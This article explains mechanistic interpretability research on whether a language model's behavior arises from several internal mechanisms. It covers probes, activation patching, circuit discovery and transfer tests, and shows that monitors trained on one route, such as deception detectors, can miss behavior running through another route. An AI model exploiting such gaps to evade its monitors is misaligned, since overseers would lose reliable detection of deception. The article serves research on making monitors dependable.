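# Does one model behavior rely on many internal mechanisms, and what does that mean for monitors?

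## What does it mean for one behavior to have several mechanisms?

A neural network is a program whose rules come from training on examples, not from a programmer. People use labels such as "refused the request", "deceived the user" or "classified the picture as a horse" to describe what it does. A *behavior* is what the network outwardly does under one of these labels, and a *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces the behavior on a given input. Training pushes the network toward the right outputs without specifying how to compute them, so the same behavior can come from different mechanisms on different inputs. This is called *mechanistic heterogeneity*.

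This matters to anyone who builds an *internal monitor*, a detector that reads the numbers inside a model, not only its text, to flag a behavior such as deception. Engineers fit a monitor to examples. If deception in the examples runs through one mechanism and deception in real use runs through another, the monitor may do very well in testing and then miss the real deception. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are still fairly hopeful about such detectors. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that even a crude one, which cannot tell a model that recognizes deception from a model that is deceiving, could help to catch the second. How much such detectors help depends partly on how many mechanisms can produce deception.

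### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector is a running total:

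h(ℓ) = h(0) + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionℓ + MLPℓ)

This running vector is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which a transformer's components exchange information. Because it is a sum, two components can both write the same information into it, and a later layer reads only the total.

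*Activations* are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations along which some property of the input or output varies. If a model has a direction φ for "this text is in French", the dot product of φ with the residual stream roughly measures how French the text is, and adding φ to the stream should push the model toward French. The idea that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law, since researchers have found concepts that take up several dimensions or that a model combines nonlinearly.

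Single neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that finds better units by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. A residual stream of 768 numbers might have a dictionary of 6,144 features, with a few dozen active on any one token. The features depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had one.

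### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive answers, records the activations for each, and fits weights that give the deceptive answers high scores and the honest ones low scores. These weights form a direction in activation space.

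The usual measure of a probe is its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

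A high AUC does not mean that the model uses what the probe reads. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. To find out what causes a behavior, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the effect. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations during a run. *Ablation* removes a direction or a component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs.

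We can't tell from a successful intervention how many mechanisms control a behavior. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing may not be the only structure inside the model that controls refusal.

*Activation patching* is similar to ablation but more precise. It replaces a component's activation with the value that the same component had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching components that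 only register "this is an English sentence" or "the answer is a place" does not change the answer.

Patching has two versions. *Noising* puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give very different results, which matters when a network has more than one route to the same output.

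### Circuits, and a task for finding them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behavior on a task. The most common task in this literature is *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the right answer is the name that isn't the subject.

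*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The circuit contains 26 of those heads. At its core, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The paper measures performance by the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before the scores are turned into probabilities. The full model averaged 3.56. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

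Later work usually corrects for what is left when the circuit itself is gone. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define *faithfulness* as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. If the full model scores 4.0, the ablated baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. The number can leave the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right name, and a circuit that leaves such heads out can score above the full model. A circuit that scores below the baseline gets a negative value.

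Researchers compare the structure of two circuits by counting the connections, or edges, they share. *Jaccard overlap* is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. Two circuits of ten edges each that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or about 0.43. If each circuit were a random 5% of a large model's edges, the expected overlap would be only about 0.03. A value like 0.43 is therefore open to interpretation, because the circuits have a lot in common but also differ in more than half of the edges involved.

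Most circuits now come from automated searches. In the standard method, as Rai and colleagues describe it, a program estimates how much each edge contributes to the output on each example, averages these scores over the whole dataset, and keeps enough of the top-ranked edges to reach a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. This produces one circuit for the dataset and treats every example as an instance of the same computation, without checking whether it is.

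### Three claims that sound alike

"This behavior has several mechanisms" can mean at least two different things, and a third claim often passes for one of them.

Having several mechanisms can mean mechanistic heterogeneity, as defined earlier, where the model uses one mechanism on some inputs and another on others. For example, a model might solve IOI one way when the sentence mentions two people and another way when it mentions three. This claim is about a set of inputs, so an experiment on a single prompt can't establish it.

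It can also mean that several mechanisms contribute to the same output on a single input. These are *parallel mechanisms*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which defines a mechanism as the chain of causes from an input to a behavior, discusses an example in a small language model called Pythia 70M. Earlier work traced the model's ability to continue a list numbered 1, 2 and 3 with 4 to two mechanisms acting together, one that promotes the next item in any ordered series and one that copies earlier elements of the list. Parallel mechanisms are hard to find when each would be enough alone, because removing one doesn't change the output. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and Mueller argues that experiments that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

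Backup heads in GPT-2 small are a borderline case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do the copying took over. It would be odd to count these backup heads as a second mechanism at work on ordinary sentences, but also odd to leave them out of an account of what the model can do. However we classify them, they distort measurements. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the original component's true effect.

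A third claim, easily confused with these two, is that several different circuits can accurately describe one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork, and they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. Nobody would conclude that the network has 85 mechanisms. The paper leaves open whether having so many explanations is a problem. It may be one for someone who wants the single true account of the network, but someone who wants to predict or control the network can use any account that lets them do so.

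Biologists call it *degeneracy* when structurally different elements serve the same function, an idea Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out in 2001. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* notes that the genetic code is the classic case, since several codons (three-letter units of genetic code) stand for the same amino acid. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) borrow the term for language models in which different circuits carry out the same computation.

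These claims are easy to confuse because one observation can fit more than one of them. Suppose a researcher extracts one circuit from two-person sentences and another from three-person sentences, and the two share few edges. The model may handle the two kinds of sentence differently (heterogeneity), or the search may have picked two of the many circuits that describe one computation. A *transfer test* helps to separate these explanations by measuring how faithful the two-person circuit is on three-person sentences. It should do badly under heterogeneity, but about as well as the three-person circuit if the two are only alternative descriptions.

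### A toy network with two routes

A network simple enough to check by hand shows how each of these tools can go wrong. Imagine one that flags phishing emails. Cue A is a request for a password and cue B is a misspelled bank name. Unit A outputs 1 if cue A is present and 0 otherwise, and unit B does the same for cue B. The network flags the email, by outputting 1, if either cue is present:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

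The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this function to test circuit searches on an OR gate.

| Email contains | Output | Output with unit A ablated | Output with unit B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cue A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
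| cue B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Emails with only one cue show heterogeneity because the flag depends on unit A for some and unit B for others. Emails with both cues show parallel mechanisms.

When an email contains both cues, ablating either unit alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In a dataset with equal numbers of A-only, B-only and two-cue emails, ablating either unit alone lowers the average output from 1 to 2/3. These two drops add up to 2/3, but ablating both units lowers the average by 1, to 0. The extra 1/3 comes from the two-cue emails, whose output drops only when both units are ablated.

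Denoising does better here. If we patch unit A's activation from a two-cue email into a run on an email with neither cue, the flag comes on. The same is true of unit B, so denoising finds both routes. In a network that needs both cues at once, noising finds both units and denoising does not. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalize this result to show that noising recovers AND gates completely but not OR gates, while denoising does the opposite. Most circuit searches rely on noising, so they tend to miss parallel mechanisms. Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search and comparing the results.

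The averaged circuit depends on the mix of emails. If 90% of the flagged emails have only cue A and 10% have only cue B, the average score is 0.9 for the connection from unit A and 0.1 for the connection from unit B. A circuit with just the A connection gives the right output on 90% of these emails, so its faithfulness is (0.9 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.9. This exceeds the usual target of 80%, so the search stops, but the circuit's faithfulness on B-only emails is 0. With an even split, one connection reaches only 0.5, so the search keeps both and faithfulness rises to 1. That circuit is complete, but it looks like a single mechanism with two parts, even though no email in the dataset used both. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in real models can similarly match average performance on a task but describe individual examples poorly.

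If every email has both cues, the result depends on the search method. Conmy and colleagues' method removes connections one at a time when doing so does little harm. On an OR gate, it dropped whichever input it reached first and then had to keep the other. Two runs in opposite orders would give two perfectly faithful circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0. Gradient-based methods, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly, can miss both connections. With both cues present, the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so a small change to either unit leaves the output at exactly 1.

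Wang and colleagues check for omissions of this kind with a test they call *completeness*. The test removes the same components from the circuit and the full model, then compares their outputs. The A-only circuit fails on two-cue emails because, with unit A removed, it outputs 0 while the full network outputs 1. Their own IOI circuit did not fully pass either. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which scores 3.56 when intact.

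The number of mechanisms in the toy network depends on how finely one describes it. At the output unit there is one mechanism, which adds up the cues and checks whether there are any. One step earlier there are two routes, and the connection that matters for A-only emails does nothing for B-only ones. I doubt that any experiment could show one level of description to be the correct one, but an experiment can test whether a tool built at a given level, using some of the inputs, keeps working on the rest.

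For example, a probe could be trained on the activations of units A and B, with A-only emails as positives and emails with neither cue as negatives. Unit B never varies in this data, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights ignores it. The AUC is 1 on new emails of the same kind, but 0.5 on B-only emails, because the probe gives them the same score as harmless ones. On an even mix of A-only and B-only emails, the AUC is 0.75. The probe detects the A-only half perfectly and misses the other half entirely, but the combined figure suggests a detector that is mediocre on both.

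One fix is to train the probe on both kinds of email. It then weights both units and ranks every email correctly, but its single direction doesn't show that there were two routes. The other fix is to place the probe after the point where the routes merge. A probe trained there on A-only emails also works on B-only emails, because both kinds produce the same signal by that point. For a monitor of deception or refusal, it therefore matters a great deal whether the model's different routes to the behavior merge somewhere inside it before it produces text.

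## Does a model process every example of one task the same way?

Since 2025, several groups have studied real language models and found that a model reuses many components from one example of a task to the next, but that the signals those components receive, and the other components that take part, change with the example. They mostly tested tasks as small as indirect object identification (IOI). For years before that, circuit research assumed that a model processes every example of a task the same way. Wang and colleagues looked for a single circuit behind IOI in 2022, and the automated searches that followed also returned one circuit per task.

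### Where the search assumes one mechanism

A standard circuit search has five steps.

1. The researcher writes several hundred prompts for the task and pairs each with a corrupted version that lacks the cue for the right answer. In IOI, the corrupted prompt puts a new name where "John" appears for the second time.
2. For every prompt x and every edge e, a program estimates how much the model's output changes if the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt instead. This estimate is the attribution score s(e, x).
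3. The program averages the scores over all n prompts: S(e) = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n.
4. It ranks the edges by S(e) and keeps them from the top down, until the circuit is faithful enough or reaches a fixed size, such as 5% of all edges.
5. The researcher measures the circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from the same dataset.

Search methods differ mainly in step 2. Patching every edge takes one run of the model per edge, which is feasible for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small but not for the million or so in a model with 8 billion parameters. Most researchers therefore estimate the effect of patching from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at one point, which takes less compute. EAP-IG is more accurate and averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input.

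Step 3 assumes a single mechanism. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.4 on all of them. Both average 0.4, so they rank equally, although half of the prompts never use the first edge. An edge that scores +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half averages 0 and drops out of the circuit. Step 5 can't reveal either problem, because the new prompts contain the same mix as the old ones.

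### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

To see what averaging does, Rai and colleagues made the assumption false on purpose. They took pairs of tasks that have little to do with each other and ran an ordinary search on 600 prompts, half from each task. One pair combined addition ("10 + 50 =") with *entity binding*, in which the model has to remember what is where. For example, a prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. The faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, were:

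| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on both tasks as the dedicated circuits. The mixed circuit combined parts of two mechanisms rather than capturing one common to both tasks, and this could not be seen from its faithfulness score. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

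The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit's faithfulness on IOI was 88% of a dedicated circuit's even when only 30% of the prompts were IOI and the rest involved copying a repeated sequence of names.

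The search can also keep one mechanism and mostly lose the other, instead of merging them. With EAP, which takes less compute, the circuit for the same mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. The phishing network in the previous section showed both errors, depending on the mix of emails. Here the mix was the same and only the estimate in step 2 differed.

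### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested whether prompts that would ordinarily count as the same task need separate circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time: the number of people in an IOI sentence, whether the sentence was active or passive, or whether it used names or labels such as "Person X". They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. A transfer failed if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the target variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain. They estimated this threshold by resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 percentage points.

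| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs behaved as a single shared mechanism would predict. The totals need some care because three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding in two models, and many of those pairs share a variant, since eight variants make 28 pairs. The threshold also counts a seven-point shortfall and a seventy-point shortfall as the same failure. On sequence completion, every circuit worked on every variant, so changing the surface of a prompt does not always change the mechanism.

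The largest group of entity-binding variants differs only in the position of the answer. Each prompt lists eight items in eight boxes and asks about one of them. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, with a gradual decline in between. Circuits for neighboring positions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth, and circuits also transferred less well between more distant positions. A blend of mechanisms whose proportions shift with position would fit these results better than a switch from one mechanism to another somewhere in the list. Rai and colleagues cite work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier circuit studies had reported one.

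The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence in the study that one task can have separate mechanisms, because neither circuit explains the model's behavior on the other variant. Edge overlap alone would hardly have distinguished these pairs, since their median overlap was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with transfer both ways. Circuits can also differ in structure and still compute the same thing, so a structural difference alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ.

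### What one-way transfer shows

Of the 136 pairs, 86 transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or that the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. The first explanation applies to more cases than it seems to, as two invented examples show.

Suppose a model adds numbers the way children learn to at school. A circuit found on sums without a carry would lack the carrying step and fail on sums that need it. A circuit found on sums with a carry would work on both kinds of sum. Most people would describe this as one mechanism with an optional step.

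In the phishing network, a circuit found on emails with only cue A contains unit A, and it fails on half of a dataset that mixes A-only and B-only emails. A circuit found on the mixed dataset contains both units, and it works on the A-only emails too. The transfer pattern is the same as for the sums, but the phishing network has two independent routes.

So one-way transfer shows that the narrower circuit lacks something the other examples need, but not whether the missing part is a further step in the same mechanism or a separate mechanism. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by deleting from the broader circuit everything that the narrower one contains. This deletion leaves unit B in the phishing network, which still flags B-only emails, while in the addition example it leaves a carrying step with nothing to carry.

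In Llama, a circuit built mostly from three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but a circuit built from two-number sums worked only on two-number sums. This transfer test doesn't rule out a separate mechanism for adding three numbers, but it would be strange to conclude that the model has one.

### Sorting the examples before the search

All of these tests need a researcher to guess in advance which examples might differ. Rai and colleagues propose to let the model's own activity suggest the groups. Their method, data-driven circuit discovery, inserts a step between 2 and 3 of the standard search:

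1. For each prompt, list the attribution scores of all edges and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total.
2. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the dimensions along which the prompts differ most.
3. Sort the prompts into groups with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group separately.

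The method separated different tasks well. For GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both kinds. Circuits from the IOI groups were faithful on IOI but had close to zero faithfulness on sequence completion, and circuits from the sequence-completion groups showed the reverse. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every circuit was faithful on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

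Within a single task, the results are weaker. For the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, the method separated the two variants almost perfectly in IOI and put 87–99% of entity-binding prompts in a group made up mostly of their own variant. But separating prompts is easier than finding mechanisms, because prompts with different wording produce somewhat different scores even if the model processes them the same way. When Rai and colleagues ran the resulting circuits, four of the seven pairs showed a clear division of labor and a fifth showed a partial one. Random groups showed a division of labor for two of the seven. For pairs with transfer in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random groups.

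The researchers also had to set the number of groups for these within-task tests, because the automatic criterion produced too many. The method can help identify possible boundaries between mechanisms, but it can't yet show how many mechanisms there are. Rai and colleagues present its groups as hypotheses.

### One circuit per prompt

Another way around averaging is to trace each prompt by itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by asking why each attention head attends where it does. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score computed from the residual streams of the two tokens, x and y. The head's weights define pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ, such that

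score = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

The score is high when the two tokens carry matching information along one of these pairs of directions. The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a program can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. It removes the most important contributions until the head no longer attends to the token. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the attention. The program then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals, working back through the model. The whole procedure needs one run of the model on one prompt.

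Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in two name orders and 15 wordings. In the ABBA order, the recipient is named first ("Mary and John … John gave … to"), and in BABA, the recipient is named second. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no visible difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording rather than the name order.

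In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, written (9,9), is one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output. It does the same job in both name orders but receives very different signals. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8,6) writes the same signal at the final word, "to". Because the two signals match, head (9,9) attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name.

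In the ABBA prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name of the pair, so head (9,9) relies instead on more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. The combined signals reaching the head in the two name orders point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative).

In Rai and colleagues' transfer tests on GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways. One of those pairs was ABBA and BABA, which differ in name order. Two very different methods therefore show that name order affects how this model processes IOI examples.

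The labels are less certain than the division into groups. One language model wrote them and another graded them, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label meant anything. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Their traces also don't follow a signal back through the MLP that produced it, so the two routes could have more in common than the traces show, or less.

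A researcher who designed a transfer test for Pythia based on GPT-2 small would compare name orders and miss the differences in wording, which matter more in Pythia.

### Inputs the model gets wrong

Averages are least reliable for rare examples, and a model's mistakes are often rare. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit can omit whatever caused those mistakes and still score almost as well on average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. Wang and colleagues' original circuit and three from automated searches gave the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, despite a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test.

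Rarity can't be the only reason circuits match wrong answers less often. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used in the search, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of that gap arises because models are often less confident when they are wrong, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers of equal confidence, several of the gaps on the science questions narrowed, but the gaps on IOI remained.

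Zhang and colleagues' case study suggests that GPT-2 small produces many of its errors through the original circuit plus attention heads that the circuit left out, rather than through a separate second mechanism. They added heads to the circuit at 63 places where it had omitted them. On new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors.

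The researchers then traced the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The original circuit contains heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In 120 of the 137 cases, replacing only the signal from these heads made the original circuit give the wrong answer. The object in the sentence was part of the cause. Swapping the information that the added heads carried about it, for example from "bone" to "snack", restored the right answer in 107 cases. So the errors mostly pass through the same final heads as the correct answers, much as the two name orders share head (9,9), but with an extra influence from earlier in the model.

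### Mechanisms that work side by side

A model can also use several mechanisms on a single example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a large dictionary of more interpretable features and graphed how the features affect each other and the output on one prompt.

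The graph for 36 + 59 has two paths, one for rough size and one for last digits. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "ends in 5". The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model needs both paths to produce the answer, so removing either one should make the answer worse. This differs from the phishing email with two cues, where one unit could fail without consequence. One could just as well call the two paths a single mechanism with two parts.

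Another prompt in the same study comes closer to real redundancy. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and combines them with the idea of a capital to reach Austin. Alongside this route, it has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The Texas route does affect the answer, since the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California.

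The model's own explanation of how it adds does not reveal the mechanism. When asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts people wrote but had to develop its own way to do it.

Other research on arithmetic points to many more than two parts. Rai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and others, which found that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, instead of one general algorithm. This is compatible with the transfer results, in which no pair of addition variants failed in both directions. Each circuit in those tests came from 600 sums, so it would contain most of the rules in the bag, and it will transfer to another set of sums that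 needs the same rules. Transfer both ways between two broad datasets therefore doesn't show that the model uses only one mechanism for each.

The parts can also be very general. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model could work out the year from the journal's volume number, 36, and its founding date. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model must use different steps to recognize the addition in a citation than in "36 + 59 =", but it uses the same digit lookup for both.

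Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a selection. The examples prove that such parallel paths exist, but not how common they are. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, nevertheless see the parallel use of unlike mechanisms as a main difference between models and human minds. They argue that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude heuristics in the same model, which affects how far anyone should trust its answers. They may overstate the difference, because people also combine estimates with memorized rules.

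### When the mechanisms disagree

The two paths for addition cooperate, but *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms that compete. In a typical prompt, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they" and the second refers to a customer as "she". The last sentence is about the technician again and leaves a blank for the pronoun. The model outputs "they" if it links the technician to the stated pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows the stereotype of the job.

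The researchers looked for all three mechanisms with *distributed alignment search*. This method learns a rotation of the residual stream so that a few of the new coordinates carry one piece of information, then swaps those coordinates between two runs. If the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts, the coordinates play a causal role. The researchers found such coordinates for all three mechanisms in each of the six models they searched this way. Success rates at the best layer ranged from 60% to 100%.

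Three successful searches don't prove that there are three separate mechanisms. The coordinates for the stated pronoun and for the stereotype behaved alike when Trinley and colleagues tested each set on the other's data, but those for the latest pronoun behaved differently. The attention heads similarly formed two routes. One copies a pronoun tied to the occupation, whether the link comes from the text or a stereotype, and the other repeats a recent word. Removing 11 heads from the first route in OLMo-2-1B, an open model, cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. Removing a single head from the second route in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, presumably because the wrong route no longer determined the answer. Each of these tests used only 50 prompts.

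Trinley and colleagues also used a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms to predict how each of ten models would divide its probability between "he", "she" and "they". The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from the stated-pronoun mechanism alone still scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models, so the mixture's high scores are weaker evidence that the mechanisms compete than the head removals are.

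Competition between routes can produce "several mechanisms" in both senses. Both routes can be active on every prompt, but if their strengths vary, one will decide the answer on some prompts and the other on the rest. A study that measured only which route decided each answer would correctly report heterogeneity, while a study of one prompt would correctly report parallel mechanisms.

### What stays the same across prompts and languages

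Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that models use part of the same mechanism for different phrasings of a task, even though they often do well on one phrasing and badly on another. They compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with lists of examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In both, some attention heads produce outputs that translate into words naming the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yields "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a producer. On average across 17 simple tasks, the two styles shared 73% of these heads.

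Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads do the same work when a prompt gives instructions as when it gives examples. They recorded the heads' average output on one style of prompt and added it while the model processed "Japan:", a prompt that didn't name a task. The model began to give capitals, and it made little difference which style the recorded output came from. The same heads' output on prompts about currencies did not have this effect.

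Much of the variation in accuracy came from how strongly the heads activated. They activated less on prompts that led to wrong answers, and strengthening them corrected some of those answers. In other cases, the prompt triggered a competing task. For example, given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" when the researchers wanted the manufacturer, Dodge. The missile example was ambiguous because North Korea could be either its producer or its country. A change in behavior is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

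The shared heads accounted for only part of performance, from as little as 10% on some tasks to as much as 90% on others. The criterion for counting a head was also generous, since a head needed only one task word among its top ten on at least a tenth of the prompts. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on *function vectors*, another internal representation of a task, which found that instructions and examples produce these vectors through mostly different heads. For one task in one model, then, instructions and examples rely on some of the same mechanisms, but not all.

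Different languages are a harder test, because the prompts may have no words in common. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that controls a point of grammar in one language, then tried it in another. For example, swapping the model's activation along one direction can change its prediction after "The man near the cabinet" from "is" to "are". They tested whether the English direction would also change the Italian "è" to "sono". Across 15 languages, four models and three grammatical constructions, directions from one language worked in others significantly better than the controls, which included directions for unrelated grammar. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax.

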